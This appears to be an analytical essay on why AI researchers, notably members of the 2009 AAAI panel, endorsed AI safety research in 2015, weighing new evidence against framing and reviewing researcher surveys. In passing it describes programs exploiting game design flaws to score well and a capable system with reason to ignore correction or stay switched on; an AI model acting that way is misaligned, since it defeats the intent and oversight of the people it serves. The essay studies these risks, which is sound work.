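Here *a* is the chance that somebody builds very capable AI within a given period, and *q* is the chance that, if so, people lose control of it with catastrophic results. The results of 2012 to 2015 bear mainly on *a*, and they gave researchers good reason to raise their estimates of it. Russell thought that two or three problems remained, including how a program could come up with high-level actions such as "unlock the door" from thousands of joystick moves. Once researchers had solved these problems, he wasn't sure that any major obstacle to human-level AI would be left. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that it would arrive before 2060. But the 2009 panel's estimates had started at 20 years, so this guess alone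 doesn't show that anybody had changed their estimate.

Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes used a grant from Musk's gift to study the open question of whether superintelligence was possible and, if so, when it might arrive. They planned to use complexity theory, the study of how quickly a problem gets harder as it gets bigger, to work out how far and how fast AI could surpass people at different kinds of thinking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bart Selman*.

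The results gave almost no information about *q*. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that DeepMind's program could never change its goal of raising the score. It couldn't tamper with the score either, since it could act only inside the game and had no robot arm. The argument for danger he found most convincing was about a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a goal that isn't quite right, such as Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the planet into paperclips. He said people had refined this argument over several years, but he cited no experiment for it. His own interest predated the evidence, since the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?"

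The literature on games contained one small piece of evidence about *q*. Mnih and colleagues mentioned earlier programs that evolved separately for each Atari game and learned to exploit design flaws in several of them. This is a real case of the problem Russell and Norvig illustrated with a vacuum cleaner, where a system scores well without doing what anyone wanted. But Mnih and colleagues treated it as a weakness of a rival method, because such tricks were unlikely to work once the game varied a little.

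Arguably, *a* and *q* are not independent. If capable AI comes sooner, people have fewer years to learn how to control it. Deep learning also made it more likely that the first very capable system would be a network trained on data, which is harder to verify than a program written line by line. Both points are reasonable grounds for raising *q*, but they are inferences from the speed and style of progress. A person who thought engineers would keep control of whatever they built had seen nothing to contradict that view.

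More direct evidence came later. In 2021, Selman described a network his group had trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. It could solve puzzles of 1,500 to 2,000 steps, far beyond any earlier program, but it had no general concept of a corner. A human player learns within a minute that a box in a corner is stuck. The network learned this separately for each corner and would push a box into any corner it had not seen used before. Selman connected this to aligning AI with human values, because a system can perform superbly and still lack knowledge that people take for granted.

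In the same interview, he told the Future of Life Institute that the consensus in 2008 was that it was "almost too early" to worry. If this is right, the panel objected mostly to the timing, and faster progress should have changed its members' views. But he was recalling a meeting from twelve years earlier, and his 2009 report with Horvitz lists scepticism about loss of control separately from scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Progress in machine vision addresses only the objection about timing.

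### Risk and threshold: a worked example

Suppose that in 2009 a researcher puts *a* at 2 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, so that the risk *p* is 0.1 per cent. She will publicly support research only if the risk is above 0.5 per cent. Then she sees what deep learning can do and raises *a* to 20 per cent, leaving *q* unchanged. The risk is now 1 per cent, above her threshold, so she signs.

Another researcher starts from the same numbers, but deep learning doesn't change his estimate of the risk, which stays at 0.1 per cent. Then somebody shows him a list of respectable problems in verification and security, and his threshold for signing drops from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. He signs too, and nobody can tell from the signatures that the two researchers had different reasons.

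A tenfold drop in the threshold sounds like a lot for a change of wording to achieve. But the inequality for research endorsement allows it quite easily. Rearranged, it says that a person endorses research when

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*r* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the loss that research could avert, *r* × *L*, is 1,000 in arbitrary units, the cost of endorsing, *c*, is 8, and the other benefits, *b*, are 3, the threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the new wording lowers *c* to 6 and raises *b* to 5.5, the threshold falls to 0.5/1,000, or 0.05 per cent. Neither *b* nor *c* has doubled or halved, but the threshold has fallen tenfold because it depends on the gap between them. When that gap is already narrow, a modest change can nearly close it.

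The first researcher's change of mind, on the other hand, requires strong evidence. Going from 2 per cent to 20 per cent means going from odds of 1 to 49 to odds of 1 to 4, which are about twelve times higher. By Bayes' rule, she should make that change only if the results she saw were about twelve times as likely if very capable AI is coming within the period as if it isn't. Selman acknowledged in an interview with Conn (2017), *Bart Selman Interview*, that earlier bursts of progress in AI had led to little, so twelve seems high for evidence consisting of image labels and Breakout scores.

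If the results were only four times as likely, *a* would rise to about 7.5 per cent and the risk to nearly 0.4 per cent, still below her threshold of 0.5.

At that point a small change of framing is enough. If it lowers her threshold to 0.3 per cent, she signs, but she would not have signed if the risk had stayed at 0.1 per cent or her threshold had not changed. Since both changes were needed, it makes no sense to ask which one was responsible. In 2021 Selman also recalled both causes, crediting Russell and Tegmark with bringing the concerns to the forefront, "combined with the fact that we see the system starting to work".

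AI progress can also lower the threshold, even if the framing stays the same. When AI was mostly an academic subject, research on making it dependable had few immediate uses. That research became more valuable once companies were putting AI into cars and phones, so *b* rose even for people who never thought about superintelligence. The near-term half of the priorities document would have been much less attractive in 2009, when fewer of the systems it discusses were close to working.

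### Telling the two apart

The most useful data would be forecasts from each signatory before and after 2012. If new evidence was responsible for the shift, the same people should expect capable AI sooner than they used to. Surveys of researchers can't settle this unless the same people answer each time. Shorter forecasts wouldn't be enough either, since Selman reported in his slides that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this".

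A blunter letter that names loss of control would also distinguish the two researchers. A sceptic could not sign it without seeming to share that concern, so the threshold for signing stays near 0.5 per cent, and only the researcher who now puts the risk at 1 per cent should sign.

If the new results persuaded people to worry about advanced AI, those who understood the results best should have changed their minds most. Ng helped to produce one of the speech recognition records and still saw no point in worrying. LeCun, a specialist in neural networks, stayed sceptical too. Their views count against the explanation that new evidence changed minds, but less than they seem to, because someone who has believed in neural networks for decades isn't surprised when they work and so has less to revise than a colleague who had written them off.

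The reasons people gave at the time also help show whether progress in AI had won them over. In January 2015, Selman cited machine perception. Two years later he gave Conn a different kind of reason: the risk was certainly "not zero", and even a small probability of a very bad outcome deserved serious work by some part of the field. He could have said the same in 2009, before any of the new results. Dietterich and Horvitz, who both signed, wrote in 2015 that there had been little progress towards general intelligence, which would be surprising if progress had won them over.

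A long setback in AI would have been the clearest test of these explanations. Researchers who signed because AI was speeding up would probably have lost interest if it slowed down, whereas those who liked the problems in verification and security would have had no reason to stop. No such setback came. Puzzles like the one about the Styrofoam table make up the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. By 2019, several programs got more than 90 per cent of them right, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). In 2020, a system succeeded at 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

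## What members of the 2009 panel said and signed in 2015

Selman told the Puerto Rico conference that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had come to feel differently since the 2009 panel, but he didn't name them. The panel's members are the best people to check, because their names are on record and anyone can compare them with the signatures on the 2015 letter. Several members also told reporters that year how likely they thought loss of control was.

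### Eight of the 25

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists all 25 panel members. *AI Magazine* printed the Future of Life Institute's letter with the names of about 110 early signatories. Eight people appear on both lists: cognitive scientist Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes of Harvard, and Bart Selman.

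Eight is a minimum, since other panel members may be among the thousands of signatories the magazine left out. The Future of Life Institute (2016) keeps a page for the complete list. The institute checks every signature by email and filters out spam, but it calls a signature verified only if it has taken a further step, such as contacting the person. An eminent person's name added later and not marked as verified would be weaker evidence than one among the first hundred.

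David Waltz, who led the panel's subgroup on ethics and law, died in 2012 and so could not have signed. Of the other 24 members, at least a third signed. Attending the Asilomar meeting seems to have made no difference. Of these 24, six of the 18 who attended signed early, as did two of the six who missed it, Etzioni and Mackworth.

More than 100 of the printed signatories were not on the panel. They include Russell, who signed first, and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The panel's report is not evidence of what these people thought in 2009, so their signatures can't show that members of a sceptical panel changed their minds.

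It is also hard to say what each of the eight believed in 2009. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall" scepticism without attributing views to individuals, so some members may have disagreed. Dietterich had played down the singularity to a reporter, and Horvitz had compared it to the Rapture. Boden may never have dismissed the danger. By the time the letter came out, she was an adviser to CSER, which studies threats to human survival.

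### The members missing from the printed list

Of the panel members who did not sign the 2015 letter, Andrew Ng has the best-documented views. In February 2015 he told a reporter that people who were "shipping AI technology" could see no "realistic path" from their work to the disasters that worried Musk and Hawking, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. A year later he was still comparing the worry to overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did expect robots to put people out of work. The letter's attachment asked for research on job losses, so Ng could have signed without giving up his view of killer robots.

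People missing from the January letter's printed list of signatories did not necessarily disapprove of it. Barbara Grosz is not on the list, but in July 2015 she signed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2015) names her first among its notable signatories and counts 2,981 AI and robotics researchers who joined her. A ban is a much stronger demand than anything in the January letter, so she was evidently willing to take a public position on a danger she considered real. Manuela Veloso isn't on the printed list either, though she accepted a grant from Musk's gift a few months after the letter. Either may have signed the letter after the first hundred or so people, or not have got round to it.

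### What Horvitz and Dietterich said that January

Horvitz was the third person to sign. Later that month he recorded a video to mark a prize from AAAI, and in it he brought up the fear that people would lose control of "certain kinds of intelligences". The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted him as saying, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He held this view even though he thought AI systems might one day be conscious. He did acknowledge a danger to privacy, because AI can draw intimate conclusions by "weaving together" scattered data.

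He said he was confident because people would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use, so it makes sense that he signed. If I expect a bridge to stand because engineers will inspect it every year, I have good reason to pay for the inspections. He and Bostrom may also have disagreed less than the headlines implied. Horvitz was estimating the risk that would remain after people took precautions, and Bostrom was warning about what would happen if they didn't.

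On 26 January, during AAAI's winter conference in Austin, Dietterich and Horvitz published their post on the benefits and risks of AI. They wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They immediately added that a great deal of work remained to be done on the risks of relying on AI, including programming errors, cyberattacks, and machines that take instructions too literally. They asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on these risks, and they opposed putting AI in charge of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely.

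Readers who feared superintelligence disagreed about whether this was friendly. A member of the LessWrong forum quoted part of the post and presented it as an attempt to play down the risk. The member complained that Dietterich and Horvitz called literal-minded machines an old problem, but then prescribed remedies far beyond anything AI could do, such as a system that notices when it has misunderstood its instructions. The member also complained that they hadn't considered that superintelligence might make control a different kind of problem. Other members thought the quotation unfair. One pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories of the 2015 letter, and took them to be telling the public that the field was dealing with safety and could use more money for it. The critic agreed to change the headline, and the discussion is now called *(misleading title removed)*.

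The second reading seems closer to me-too reassurance than to alarm, and Dietterich's later remarks support it.

In March 2015 he welcomed Musk's $10 million as part of the "long-overdue attention" to the risks of AI, four months before he won a share of the money. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, quotes him as saying that the biggest risk was that complicated algorithms "may not always work". A computer can beat people at chess and still make a bad move. He again made the comparison to science fiction, this time about machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people. But Russell and Bostrom weren't predicting such machines, and a machine can pursue the wrong goal without self-awareness or malice.

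### The October article and the case against an explosion

Nine months after the letter, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) set out their position more fully in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that many computer scientists read. They argue that an intelligence explosion "runs counter" to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, which limits how well any algorithm can learn and reason.

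They don't spell out the argument, but an example shows how it might go. For many planning and reasoning problems, no known method is fast in every case, and the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, and a machine can solve problems with 50 parts in an hour. It designs a successor that is a thousand times as fast. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, the successor can handle 60 parts in an hour. A third machine, a thousand times faster again, can handle 70. It is a million times as fast as the first but can solve problems only 20 parts larger. If designing a better machine is a problem of this kind, each generation will be harder to produce than the last, and the explosion will die out.

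Other computer scientists were making the same case, including Michael Littman of Brown University, who had not been on the panel. In an article for Live Science that January, he tested the idea of runaway intelligence against complexity theory. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) records that he called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction".

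The argument is weaker than it looks, because the theory mostly concerns exact answers and the hardest cases. A machine may do very well with good approximations and typical cases. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is also hard in theory, but Selman told the Future of Life Institute that traditional planning programs could manage only about 100 pushes, a small fraction of what his group's network achieved. That gain came from a better method, a possibility the example with 2ⁿ steps leaves out. Complexity also limits human brains, so it can't by itself show that machines will stall near the human level.

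Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had done formal work to explore an intelligence explosion in depth, although some members of the 2009 panel had asked for technical work on the subject. They also allowed that a system that redesigns itself might still make "significant jumps" in ability.

They also thought that even a fairly stupid autonomous system could do great harm if, without careful oversight, it controlled weapons, a large part of the financial markets, or equipment for making billions of biologically active molecules. So the complexity argument supports the 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion, but not its doubts about loss of control.

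### Five risks and a disobedient broom

The article asks computer scientists to concentrate on five classes of nearer-term risk, two more than in January.

| Risk | What might go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | The software contains errors, or meets a situation nobody foresaw | A second process that watches the system and intervenes |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker tampers with the training data or the system's preferences | Programs that learn to recognise malware |
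| "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | The system does what people said instead of what they meant | Systems that reason about intentions and ask for directions |
| Shared autonomy | A person takes over suddenly without understanding the situation | Systems that anticipate the handover and brief the person |
| Social and economic effects | Automation widens the gap between national income and typical wages | Policies that spread the gains |

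Dietterich and Horvitz discuss superintelligence under the third class. They describe a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible", and ask whether it would drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians. They write that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on this theme, in which people have failed to instruct the machine correctly, and that this "is not a new problem". The fourth class includes accidents in aviation that happened after pilots took over from an autopilot.

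Dietterich and Horvitz treated superintelligence as an ordinary engineering problem, as did Russell, Dewey and Tegmark when they put it under the heading of validity. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did this to make an exotic fear respectable, while Dietterich and Horvitz did it to make the fear look ordinary and therefore less frightening. Both approaches lead to the same research, so the two sides could recommend it together.

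Dietterich and Horvitz say that a system must always be open to feedback, but they don't discuss why a very capable one might resist it. Their title suggests the problem they leave out. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. His instruction was poor, but the house floods because he can't correct it. A well-designed car will obey a passenger who shouts "slow down", but Bostrom and Soares feared a system with a reason to ignore such an order.

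### How their request changed within the year

The October article no longer contains the sentence about science fiction. In January, the authors had attributed "all" their examples, including superintelligences that threaten humanity, to faulty instructions. In October, they said this of "many" dystopian scenarios. They also said that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They wanted to know whether superintelligence could lead to "even temporary" losses of control, and wanted researchers to develop safety practices if the risk turned out to be significant.

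The article is a very clear example of endorsing research without much belief in the risk. Its next sentence says that the near-term problems are still more important. The article supports long-term research more explicitly than the January blog post did nine months earlier. The change may have been a response to critics of the post, or may simply reflect more careful writing for a professional magazine than for a blog. The article also shares much of the 2009 report's outlook and recommends the panel as a model for further study.

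### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni was the fifteenth signatory, and the following year he tried to show that his colleagues weren't afraid. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long records of important work in AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows, or 41 per cent, replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

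| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Since 92.5 per cent of the replies fell into the last two rows, Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he had not asked about a threat. They pointed out that he could have used the same figures to write the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom's survey, which included the 100 most cited AI researchers, had asked about the consequences. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. They added that the worst effects of climate change are more than 25 years away, yet nobody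 ignores it for that reason.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, because the poll measured *a*, the chance that somebody builds very capable AI within a given time, while Etzioni drew a conclusion about the overall risk. Their own figure also has a weakness. Only 31 per cent of the people in Bostrom's survey responded, and those who found the subject interesting were probably more likely to do so. In Etzioni's poll, 113 Fellows, a majority, didn't reply. If all of them had expected superintelligence within 25 years, the share who expected it that soon would be 62 per cent instead of 7.5. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the Fellows who didn't reply.

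The poll was anonymous, so we can't identify answers from members of the 2009 panel, but it is still useful evidence about senior researchers. Machines had been getting much better at seeing and hearing for about four years, yet none of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter thought it would never come. If new evidence had transformed the profession's expectations, one would expect at least a few bolder answers. Without the same poll from 2009, however, we can't tell whether the share who answered "never" had recently fallen.

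Etzioni's position seems to have changed little. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he maintained that scientists should assess the risk from data and complained that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had made much the same complaint about the press in connection with the 2015 letter.

### How Selman's view changed

Selman's view changed gradually. In his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, he reported that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching and asked what they could agree to do about it. He thought the biologists of 1975 had an easier task, because their experiments put the researchers themselves at risk and they could contain the danger physically. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy self-driving cars need. He preferred to add safeguards, such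 as separate AI modules that would "watch" over a running system. That month he told Popular Science that an AI takeover was not much of a worry.

By February 2017 he had signed another set of principles, which included a call to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. He told Conn that he had always thought of AI as "a fairly academic discipline" with no direct effect on society, but that this was changing rapidly.

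In 2021, when he was president of AAAI, Bart Selman told the Future of Life Institute that AI with general abilities like a person's was perhaps 20 to 25 years away, and that he believed superintelligence was inevitable if humanity survived. But he thought the risk of it turning on people was "manageable". He doubted a superintelligence would outclass people at everything. It might, for example, find proofs that no mathematician could, but have nothing better to say about income inequality than a human politician. In an undated Future of Life Institute statement titled *Bart Selman*, he says researchers need to guard against "potential existential risks" because nobody can fully understand where AI is heading.

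Selman's expectations about AI's progress rose first, and his public concern about existential risk grew after he had signed the letter and helped to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Working on a problem may well make people take it more seriously, in which case the framing could have influenced his beliefs by drawing him into the research. But AI also improved enormously over those years, and his history alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

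### Who signed the extinction statement

In 2023 hundreds of researchers, including at least six members of the 2009 panel, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The 2015 letter did not mention that risk.

| | Listed in 2023 | Not among the names found in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Early signatory in 2015** | Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman | Boden, Dietterich, Etzioni, Mitchell, Parkes |
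| **Not on the printed list in 2015** | McAllester, McIlraith, Wellman | Thirteen others, including Grosz, Ng and Veloso |

Three of the eight early signatories of the 2015 letter also signed in 2023, compared with three of the other 16 members. These numbers are too small to establish a connection. Eight names picked at random from the 24 would include at least three of the six 2023 signatories about 30 per cent of the time. Signing the mild 2015 letter was therefore a poor guide to who would sign the blunt 2023 text.

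The panel members' histories differ too much to say that the group changed its mind. Dietterich endorsed research in 2015 while repeating the sort of doubts he had expressed in 2009, and his name is not among those found on the 2023 statement. The framing explanation fits him well, although he may have needed little persuading, since the panel had supported similar research in 2009. Etzioni also signed a moderate letter and kept arguing against alarm. Ng remained openly sceptical and isn't on either list.

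Horvitz's views are harder to determine. In 2015 he didn't believe that people would lose control of AI, but eight years later he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had probably become more worried, since it would be odd to give a remote possibility that priority, though he could have reasoned, as he did in October 2015, that even a very small risk deserves attention. If he did become more worried, it happened well after he signed the 2015 letter and can't explain why he signed it.

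The signatures of Mackworth, Mitchell and Parkes are, on their own, weak evidence of what they believed in 2015. Boden was already advising a centre on existential risk. Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman signed only the later, blunter statement, so there is no evidence that the mild wording of 2015 won their support.

David McAllester isn't on the printed list of people who signed the 2015 letter, though he signed the statement about extinction eight years later. His is the most surprising case because in 2009 he already expected machines to outthink people one day, even though he chaired the subgroup that advised reassuring the public. His absence from a list that has Dietterich and Etzioni near the top suggests that the letter didn't simply gather the panel members who already took very capable AI seriously.

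## Surveys and experiments on how wording changes opinion

The 2009 panel members who signed in 2015 saw only one version of the letter, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a blunter one. Measuring the effect of wording requires giving different wordings to comparable people. Researchers have done this several times since 2016, mostly in questionnaires about the chance of disaster and the value of safety research.

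### Two questions about one event

Katja Grace, whose forecasting project won a small grant from Musk's gift in 2015, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 published researchers answered, and compares it with the earlier ones.

Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two forecasts should be close.

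They are decades apart. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, which had 1,580 respondents.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
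| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may well make full automation seem further off.

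A second comparison is cleaner because the event stayed the same. Half the respondents gave probabilities for a set of years, and the other half gave years for a set of probabilities. In 2023, the first group put an even chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while the second group put it 17 years away. The format was assigned at random, so it must account for nearly all of the difference.

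Events have also changed these forecasts, but unevenly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier, although AI improved a great deal. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers can evidently watch their field advance for years without expecting human-level AI much sooner, so better image recognition may not have changed forecasts before 2015.

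### Loss of control and lightning

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also varied their question about catastrophe. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second question covers only some of the disasters included in the first, so its probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer was 5 per cent to the broad question and 10 per cent to the narrow one.

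The medians exaggerate the contradiction because people prefer round numbers. The shares who gave at least 10 per cent were 47 and 51 per cent, a difference just large enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Still, limiting the question to loss of control should have lowered the estimates, and it didn't.

Survey estimates of the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel doubted also vary with the question. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds to an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after matching them. These are different claims, but a person with a firm opinion about runaway progress would probably give them closer odds.

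A plainer name may help as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers counted the automation of AI research, the first step of an intelligence explosion, among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about the explosive growth that might follow.

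The largest effect of wording on record comes from changing how the question presents probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends her survey's methods, describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. They gave one group of respondents examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. A reduction of that size would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

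Grace says that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and she doubts that her own respondents write 5 per cent when they mean something tiny. But the result suggests that some people who give a probability of extinction have no settled figure in mind. If so, wording can change their answer for *p*, the probability of catastrophe, without changing what they expect to happen.

### Support rose while the typical risk estimate stayed put

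Each round of Grace's survey also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who wanted more was 49 per cent in 2016, 68 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points between samples of that size. The rise may understate the change in opinion, because safety research had grown by 2022 and respondents who wanted more were comparing against a higher level.

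The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, stayed at 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while support for safety research grew by about 20 points over the same period. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the broad question about extinction doubled to 10 per cent, but support for safety research rose by only two points.

We would expect this if the two attitudes were only loosely connected, but it doesn't show that wording was the cause, because other beliefs had also changed by 2022. The median estimated chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent to 10, and people who have become less hopeful about AI have a reason to want more safety research even if they don't expect extinction. Wider use of AI had also increased the everyday benefits of safety research.

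Public support depends heavily on what is being proposed. In 2024, 72 per cent wanted more safety research, but only 34 per cent said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34 per cent said the same of faster progress. The 2015 letter called for more safety research but not for slower progress.

Grace and colleagues also ran a small test of combining near-term and long-term concerns. Until 2023, their question about safety research came with four examples. In 2023 they added a fifth, about bias in AI systems, for a random half of respondents. Adding this near-term concern made no difference to the answers. This is weak evidence against the idea that familiar problems make unfamiliar ones more acceptable, although the first four examples may already have had whatever effect examples can have.

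Another set of questions described the danger in technical terms. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Many researchers therefore accept Russell's problem but share some of Ng's doubt about whether anyone can usefully work on it yet.

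### Sceptics who want researchers to worry

Averages can't show whether the same person doubts the danger and supports the research, but a smaller survey comes closer to showing this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students, academics and engineers with experience in machine learning. Most agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78 per cent in the abstract, 77 in the body of the paper), and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

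Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 per cent of these experts must have thought the risks exaggerated and still wanted researchers to be concerned about them, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions. Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Dietterich took a similar position in 2015, and other experts evidently shared it.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent "had heard of" it, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent must have known a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. Even so, many more people endorsed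 concern about catastrophe than knew one of the main arguments for it.

Field found that people familiar with the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about the subject. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

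### What researchers mention without a prompt

Survey questions about extinction suggest the idea to people who might not have mentioned it themselves. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked 4,260 researchers an open-ended question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3 per cent of the answers, and alignment and control for another 4 per cent. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were all more common.

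Grace's respondents in December 2024 saw a list of possible problems and could mark as many as they liked as concerning. Misinformation again came near the top, at 83 per cent, but 46 and 43 per cent marked the two scenarios about powerful systems with the wrong goals. Nearly half of researchers accept this worry when it is listed beside others, as it was in the priorities document, though few volunteer it. The comparison of the two surveys is rough, because people who may name only one worry will leave out others they also take seriously.

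O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities, as Grace does, treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies that 15 per cent of the people she contacted in 2023 took part in her survey, compared with 4 per cent in O'Donovan's.

### Which texts researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Technical pieces by machine-learning researchers got the highest ratings. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* came first. Joe Carlsmith's philosophical talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just behind Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Readers said they disliked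 philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears, and wanted empirical evidence from people in the field.

Commenters on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, the LessWrong version of the study, found a serious problem with reading this result as strong support for the approach that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to disagree with. One commenter concluded that researchers objected to the other texts' content rather than their presentation. Another wanted a follow-up that swapped the authors' names, to see how much of the preference was for people with status in the field.

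Gates and Burns also did not measure whether anybody changed their mind. Readers can find a text pleasant because it doesn't challenge their opinions. The same doubt applies to the mild 2015 letter.

### Experiments that tried to change minds

In 2016, Scott Alexander ran the largest experiment on persuasion itself, with more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI is dangerous: a popular introduction from the website Wait But Why, a draft FAQ by Alexander, a more academic piece by Lyle Cantor and an essay on extinction by Michael Cohen. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 per cent of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

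Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, and the average rose by about half a point. Readers of the four AI essays ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the differences among the four essays were too small to distinguish from chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

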